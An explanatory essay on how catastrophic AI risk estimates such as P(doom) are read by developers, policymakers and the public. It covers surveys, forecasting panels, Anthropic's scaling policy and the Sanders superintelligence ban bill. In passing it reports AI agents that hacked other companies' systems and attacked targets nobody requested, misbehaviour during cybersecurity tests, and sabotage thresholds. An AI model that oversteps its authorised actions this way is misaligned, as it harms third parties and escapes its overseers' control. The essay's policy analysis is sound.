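# How policymakers, developers, investors and the public read and act on estimates of catastrophic AI risk

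## What an estimate of catastrophic AI risk says

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk is a person's or group's probability that AI will cause very great harm, ranging from an event that kills fifty people to human extinction. AI researchers give such estimates in surveys, forecasters on panels, and the heads of AI companies in interviews. The best-known kind is P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

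The name P(doom) borrows the notation of probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Its earliest known use seems to be a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. For more than a decade it remained forum shorthand and something of a dark joke. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, began to warn publicly of the dangers. By that December the New York Times was writing about P(doom) as a grim new metric for Silicon Valley, and the following year an Australian rock band named its record label after it. Newspaper readers usually get only the number, without the chance forum users have to ask what the speaker means by doom and by when he expects it.

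### A number for a belief

Most probabilities that people meet in daily life come from counting. An insurer that knows how many houses out of a million burned down last year can put a probability on a fire next year. Nobody can count past extinctions caused by AI, so a figure of 10% here is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes that a thing will happen. Someone who gives 10% finds the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten, and should not mind which of the two to bet on. (The comparison limps a little, since nobody collects on a bet about extinction, but it does fix what the number means.)

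People often estimate catastrophic AI risk by combining estimates of the steps that would lead to it. In 2023, Bengio said he had arrived at about 20%. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better-than-even chance that AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for other things too, using the calculation to organise his judgment rather than replace it.

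A forecaster who makes hundreds of predictions can check whether roughly one in ten of the events she gave a 10% chance happened. An estimate of the risk of a one-off catastrophe can't be checked this way. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, extinction can follow a low estimate, or survival a high one, so a single outcome would not show who had judged well.

### Event, period, condition and judge

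A reader who sees only "10%" needs to know what event it refers to, over what period, under what conditions, and who made the estimate. Each of these can change the figure a great deal.

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ in the event they cover. Extinction in the strict sense means that no human is left alive, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that even a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Most surveys ask about something wider. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which also covers a future where people are alive but have permanently lost control of their affairs. Other thresholds are far lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts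 answer the same questions over several rounds. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, so a sufficiently expensive event would count even if nobody died. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome in 2025–2030.

Even the same person's estimate can change with the event being estimated. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a probability of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that it would go extinct as a result of building it.

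The period is missing more often than any newspaper reader would guess. The main AI Impacts question has none. Neither does the statement of Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher who sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Without a period, one cannot compare two figures at all. With one, the conversion is simple, provided the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)^n, so the probability P over the whole period is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Turned round, this gives

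r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 10% risk over ten years equals a constant annual risk, r, of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. This is slightly above 1% because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened in earlier years. A 10% risk over a century is about 0.105% a year, roughly a tenth as much. If a risk of 10% per decade lasted from 2026 to 2100, the total would be about 54%.

A small slip in wording can change the yearly risk that an estimate implies. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10% "within the next decade", but the summary at the top of the article has "this decade". If that means by the end of 2029, the implied yearly risk roughly triples, from about 1% to about 3%.

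An estimate can also depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat the figure. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Somebody who expects regulation could accept that figure and still hold a much lower overall estimate. When the Delphi experts assumed pragmatic mitigations instead of business as usual, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. So people who give a low estimate may already be assuming the measures that others demand because of a high one.

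Expertise in AI does not by itself produce agreement about the risk, and prominent people who know the technology well give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. At a question session in June 2024, Hinton gave more than 50% as his own impression, and 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke in September 2025 of a 25% chance "that things go really, really badly", without defining the event or giving a date. Elon Musk's figures range from about 10% to 30%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, gave less than 0.01% in 2024 and considered extinction by asteroid more likely. Groups also disagree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (a person with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while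 the median AI expert gave 3%.

### What AI researchers answer

Surveys put the same question to many people. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports median probabilities of 5% or 10% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, depending on the wording. Respondents also estimated the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming it is built. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%, down from 14% a year earlier.

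The next round went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, gives a median of 10% on the general extinction question and a mean of 18.3%. The mean is higher than the median, or middle answer, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median alone describes the researchers' views poorly because their answers vary so widely. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Hanania, points out that a quarter of the researchers were at 1% or below and another quarter at 25% or above.

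The median on the general question thus doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but that is not good evidence of a collapse in researchers' confidence. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in answers can make the median jump. In 2023, about 47% of those who got the general question gave 10% or more. In 2024, the share was 51% with the three versions of the question pooled. That increase of roughly four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

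There are other reasons to treat these answers with care. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got answers from about 10% of them. Portfolio notes that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were also 21 months old on publication, which is a long time in this field, and Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Nor does giving a risk a high probability necessarily mean treating it as a high priority. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Portfolio reasonably treats these findings as consistent, since a person can put the probability of extinction at 10% and still worry mostly about deepfakes.

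Language models have also produced this figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. This is weak confirmation at best, since language models learn from human writing, which presumably includes reports of the surveys.

### One panel, three headlines

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better example of how event, period and condition fit together, because its organisers spell out all three. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, which is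 over 800 million people at today's population. Forecasters gave one set of probabilities for a world of slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and another for a world of rapid progress by 2030, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. They also answered a separate question about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert answered as follows.

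| Event | Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | None | – | 62% | – |

A journalist could accurately report from this table that a panel of experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.08%, 10% or 62%. The highest figure is 775 times the lowest. The 0.08% is for the period to 2030 and assumes slow AI progress. With rapid progress, the figure for 2030 rises to 1%, and extending the period to 2100 raises it to 10%. The 62% is for a different event, with a threshold of deaths about sixteen million times lower, and forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. The public gave that event 35%, while superforecasters,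 the group with the best forecasting record, gave it 70%, which is higher than the experts' figure.

The institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase, which holds for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a tiny base.

The table also shows how converting estimates between periods can mislead. The 10% in the rapid world comes to about 0.14% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. But the estimate rises by about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050, from 1% to 5%, and by only about 0.1% a year from then until 2100, when it reaches 10%. If these medians are read as a single curve, which is only a rough approximation, the experts see more danger per year before 2050 than after it, a difference that an even spread hides.

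An overall estimate has to weight the figure for each scenario by that scenario's probability, so neither conditional figure is the panel's overall estimate. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and a reader gave rapid progress a 25% chance. Her overall figure for 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. A second reader who accepted every number in the table but thought rapid progress 75% likely would get 8%. The two readers disagree about how fast AI will advance, so arguing about how dangerous it is would not resolve their disagreement.

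### Four audiences

Which of these figures a person needs depends on what they have to decide. Developers decide whether to keep building more capable models, which safeguards to add, and at what point to hold a model back. Policymakers decide whether to require tests, restrict a release or leave the companies alone, and they must be able to defend that choice to people who judge the odds differently. Investors and insurers decide what to finance, at what price, and which losses to cover. The event behind the 62% matters directly to insurers because somebody would file a claim afterwards. Members of the public decide how much to worry, whether to use the products, and what to ask of the politicians they elect.

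## How developers read the odds, and why most keep building

Some people who stay at AI companies fear a catastrophe, as do some who leave. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. He has said that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under control. Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, runs Anthropic.

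According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. That may explain some of their calm. But a developer can also mean the 10% literally and keep building, because the figure alone doesn't show whether the risk would fall if they stopped.

### Three readings of the same risk

Amodei thinks a careful company makes the danger smaller. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what goes on inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. In his view, people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. On this view,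 a high estimate is a reason to work harder, because it describes a situation that its author is trying to change. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

Others accept the danger and conclude that no company is handling it responsibly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". When Amodei published his own warning soon afterwards, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that his diagnosis closely matched Coxon's. The two disagreed about what to do. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, doesn't fit either camp. He expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently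 lose control of it". He wrote this as he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee.

A third group thinks the odds are overstated, or that talk of them does harm. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Yann LeCun, whose estimate of extinction is below 0.01%, wrote in 2024 that researchers did not yet have the beginnings of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat". Systems have improved enormously since, but the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he was still arguing that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, seems to think that each company can manage the risk by itself, a view he could hold even if he put the odds quite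 high. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and cited his own company's delay of a model.

Only LeCun's objection is about the odds. Huang's is about motives, and each side has a financial interest. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for caution. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that some people read Amodei's warning as a marketing ploy for that reason. He takes it at face value, because one can find flaws in an argument without deciding whether its author is sincere.

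### The case for building anyway

People who accept the risk and keep building usually rely on a counterfactual argument, which compares the world with their company in it to the world without it. Amodei puts the conclusion as a claim about overall risk: by acting carefully, Anthropic could make that risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. To get there he needs three premises:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whatever the careful developer does.
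2. A careful developer at the frontier, where companies build the most capable models, makes the outcome safer.
3. Its presence does not speed up the race, or at least not enough to cancel the gain.

Some arithmetic shows how these fit together. Let R be the risk of catastrophe without the company. Suppose its good practices remove a fraction s of that risk, and the extra competition adds a fraction a to what is left. The risk with the company is then

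R × (1 − s) × (1 + a),

which is lower than R only if a is smaller than s/(1 − s). Say the risk would be 20% without the company, and its good practices remove a tenth of it. That leaves 18%. If the faster race then adds 15% to the remaining risk, the total is 20.7%, and the world would have been slightly better off without the company. With s at a tenth, the break-even point is an acceleration effect of about 11%.

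R drops out of the condition, so the argument works or fails equally for someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50%. This is probably the main reason a developer's own estimate is such a poor predictor of whether he will stay in his job. The argument depends on s and a, and neither is easy to measure.

**Will others build anyway?** Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's rulebook for catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet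 arisen", so the argument relies on a forecast of how rivals would behave.

The forecast is plausible because every company can make the same one about the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as one in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. This gives each company a reason not to stop alone, but an equally good reason to want a rule that binds all of them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and conclude that by its own logic Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. In November 2026, Amodei did propose an outline for federal legislation.

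**Does a careful developer change the outcome?** Amodei thinks companies compete on safety as well as on products, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This is an insider's anecdote, but the spread of safety frameworks is firmer evidence. Anthropic published the first framework of its kind in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks.

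In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough. He believes the industry's best practice is still woefully inadequate, so getting everyone to copy it does too little to make up for a faster race. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build superintelligence safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz asks how the company would find out. This gap is serious because the argument needs s to be well above zero for systems that could cause a catastrophe, and success with today's models is only indirect evidence about those systems.

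The first two premises are also in some tension. If rivals follow Anthropic's example, perhaps they would follow it in slowing down too, and if they don't, the race to the top achieves little. The best reply is that rivals will copy only the measures that don't slow them down much. They might adopt a new safety test, for example, but would not give up six months of progress. But then the race to the top can spread only those measures, and the rest of safety has to come from agreements or laws.

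The builders concede the most on the question of whether their presence speeds up the race. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better from the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has navigated this tension imperfectly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi presents policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of things that fit poorly with a careful image, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research. The list also includes a company remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

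Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as supporting California's AI safety law, refusing to sell to companies based in China and delaying the release of the model Mythos. He has said that the delay, from February to June 2026, probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were large. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for safety, but weaker evidence that the field moves more slowly than it would have without Anthropic, which the premise requires.

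### From a probability to a rule

Developers can't easily use a risk estimate like 10% to make daily decisions, such as whether to sell a newly trained model, because no test can measure how much that model raises the risk of extinction. But they can test, at least roughly, whether it can do particular dangerous things. Their safety frameworks therefore rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

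Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has four thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could help expert-backed teams make novel weapons, whose damage could go far beyond COVID-19's. The third, "high-stakes sabotage", covers models that people rely on so heavily and give so much access that the models could make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

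For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding. Under them, developers should make "a strong argument" that, for instance, users of a model will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't give a number for "significantly", and earlier versions referred to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" without giving a number either.

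Those earlier versions did contain a pledge to pause. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge and in effect adopted the counterfactual argument that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, so one company should not bind itself without regard to the others. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies in the most likely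 case, where several companies are close together and some lack strong safety measures.

Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. A commenter on LessWrong, under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, went further, arguing that a promise the company could rewrite at any time had never been a promise: "That's not how commitments work." Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred an open retreat to a silent breach later. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first and then came to a similar view,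 though they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

Anthropic gained one thing from the change that bears directly on how it reads the odds. It can now admit that a risk is high and carry on. The policy commits it to regular Risk Reports, in which it must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from everyone else's. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and a separate oversight trust have to approve the report. Under the old policy, such an admission would have triggered a pause, which gave the company a reason not to make it. (In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, which keeps the appendix on competitors.)

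OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses thresholds. In the April 2025 version, a model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model could create new routes to such harm. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models require them during development as well. The same argument about competitors appears here, since OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reaching that level changed the conditions of Astra's release but did not prevent it. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced requests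 for cyberattacks.

Some researchers would rather limit the risk itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, proposes that independent assessors estimate the risk from each company and that the government enforce a maximum, for example "less than 1% existential risk per month". With the formula from the previous section, 1% a month comes to 11.4% over a year, which looks very lax for a safety limit. Hubinger's 10% over a decade averages 0.09% a month for all companies together, so a regulator who shared his estimate would find every company well inside the limit. The 1% figure is only an example, and the group presumably has a short and unusually dangerous period in mind, but the comparison shows how much depends on the number chosen. The group considers this the ideal regime, but concedes that it would need more preparation and might be hard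 to carry out competently.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies decide how much risk is too much and use that limit to set their capability thresholds. Companies would then base their daily decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably.

Anthropic's statements suggest one reason developers have not adopted a numerical limit. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A probability of extinction would be more subjective still. If an estimate above the limit means a halt, the people making the estimate also have a strong incentive to put it just below the limit, and no experiment could prove them wrong.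 And a limit that one company sets for itself does not bind the others. Outside assessors and a legal requirement would help with the incentives and with other companies, but would not make the estimate less subjective.

### "Very low" risk and a 10% chance of extinction

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, tests and risks, in which it rates the risk in words. Anthropic called the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic based this rating on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. It judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no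 new concerning properties.

In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, assessing it as "low rather than very low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A higher rating can therefore reflect either less confidence in the evidence or a more dangerous model. The company evidently takes the distinction between "low" and "very low" seriously. In June, Anthropic (2026) had issued a correction because the summary of an earlier system card gave the risk as "low" where the body had "very low".

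Anthropic can consistently rate the risk as low while Hubinger, the head of one of its safety teams, puts the chance of extinction above 10%, because the two estimates cover different things. The company's rating, which it updates every few months, applies to particular existing models with their current abilities, uses and safeguards. It also covers a limited set of events. One Anthropic risk report lists pathways such as a model sabotaging research at other AI developers, or decisions within major governments. Some of these would make a later catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. Hubinger's figure is for human extinction within ten years from any developer's AI, including systems that nobody has built yet. His remark about the missing plan was about superintelligence, so he presumably places most of the danger there.

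If a risk of 10% per decade were constant, it would come to about 0.35% for every four months, roughly the time between two Risk Reports. It's unclear from the words "very low" whether Anthropic would apply them to a 0.35% chance of extinction. If most of the danger lies with future systems, the risk from today's models must be lower than that, perhaps much lower. The rating is the right guide for a reader who wants to know whether to worry about the model on her laptop, but it gives her no information about where the industry is heading.

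Outside checks on the ratings are still rare. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz. METR's agreement is mildly reassuring about present models, but it doesn't settle how to measure the risk.

### Asking for a slower race

If no company can stop alone, the obvious next step is to ask for a way to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The software developer Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief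 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and of Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down, such as ways of checking whether others comply, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. People with very different estimates could therefore sign, since even someone who puts the risk at 1% might want to be able to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Its statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, placed the need "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to work led by the government. After that summer's security incident at OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

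In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models now, though without halting training. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he felt that nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now the models are capable enough to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His argument depends on whether safety work can keep up, not on a new probability of catastrophe, so someone could accept it without agreeing with his 25% estimate.

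He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team ongoing access much like that of its own employees, so that the team can check safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Infobae notes that this would need an exemption from US antitrust law, since competitors would have to sit down and talk about slowing their products.
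- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with due attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would be able to publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not conclusions it disliked. Infobae called this a serious measure, but observed that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. This is one of the clearer cases of a rival copying Anthropic, although Mowshowitz found by November that neither company was giving its evaluators the full access of an employee, because both had trade secrets to protect.

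In November, Anthropic went further and unilaterally slowed some of its work, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research at once. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer.

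Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus describes a similar one and a false statement there carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want stronger evidence. Amodei therefore treats the evaluators as the key to the rest of his plan, since other companies have little reason to slow down unless outsiders can confirm that one already has.

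## How policymakers read the odds

Unlike a company, a government can slow every developer under its laws, but it has to justify doing so to people who judge the odds differently. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the US Senate that AI was a national emergency and asked for a ban on superintelligence. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. President Donald Trump, faced with similar warnings in September, preferred to let the companies police themselves. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but do not ban any models.

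These politicians could all accept Hinton's figure and still disagree about whether a ban could work if other countries ignored it, and about which mistake they would regret more.

### Precaution at low odds

Sanders doesn't claim that the estimates are right. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders granted the experts' fears might be "misplaced" but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This reasoning can hold even when the odds are low, because the loss would be enormous and irreversible.

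Some arithmetic shows how low the odds can go. Suppose a ban costs society C, for instance in delayed medicines and lost growth. A catastrophe would cost L, and the ban lowers the probability of catastrophe by d. The ban is then worth its cost if

d × L > C, or d > C/L.

If the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the ban, the ban breaks even when it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is a hundredth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, and a tenth for someone who puts it at 1%. Yann LeCun, who puts it below 0.01%, would reject the ban even if it removed the whole risk. The ratio of a thousand is only an example. People who count the lives of future generations would choose a far larger one, and even a tiny risk would then be enough to justify the ban. The estimate still matters, but over a wide range of estimates it matters less than how well the ban would work.

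This may be why people with different expectations support the same bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path.

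Sanders leans heavily on the authority of such people. In his speech he also quoted Evan Hubinger's statement that people at Anthropic "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, adds that he planned to cite warnings from Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Paul Christiano. But all three lead or help to oversee companies that build frontier models. Their warnings support the claim that the danger is serious, but to justify a ban, Sanders also needs to show that it would reduce the danger more than the slower, supervised development that Amodei wants.

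Part of Sanders's answer is that the companies have had the chance to restrain themselves and have not done so. When he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the bill on 3 September, his office's statement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited incidents that summer in which AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. It also noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models' capabilities outpaced their safeguards, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This argument does not depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction. Someone who finds Hinton's figure baseless could still conclude that voluntary promises are not enough, though that conclusion alone would justify binding rules more easily than a permanent ban.

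### What the ban would cover

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and create a federal department to enforce both. The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When the bill was introduced on 23 September, the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Under the earlier wording, a regulator could have argued that some existing models were already illegal.

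Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Officials could order a system destroyed, but nobody can test for that ability directly. They would have to infer it from lesser abilities, with much the same uncertainty as people who estimate P(doom).

The pause uses a cruder and more practical measure, the amount of computation used to train a system. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the new department would adjust every year. Nobody could train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The pause therefore has no fixed end, and a president who disliked the law could prolong it, perhaps unintentionally,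 by being slow to fill the posts.

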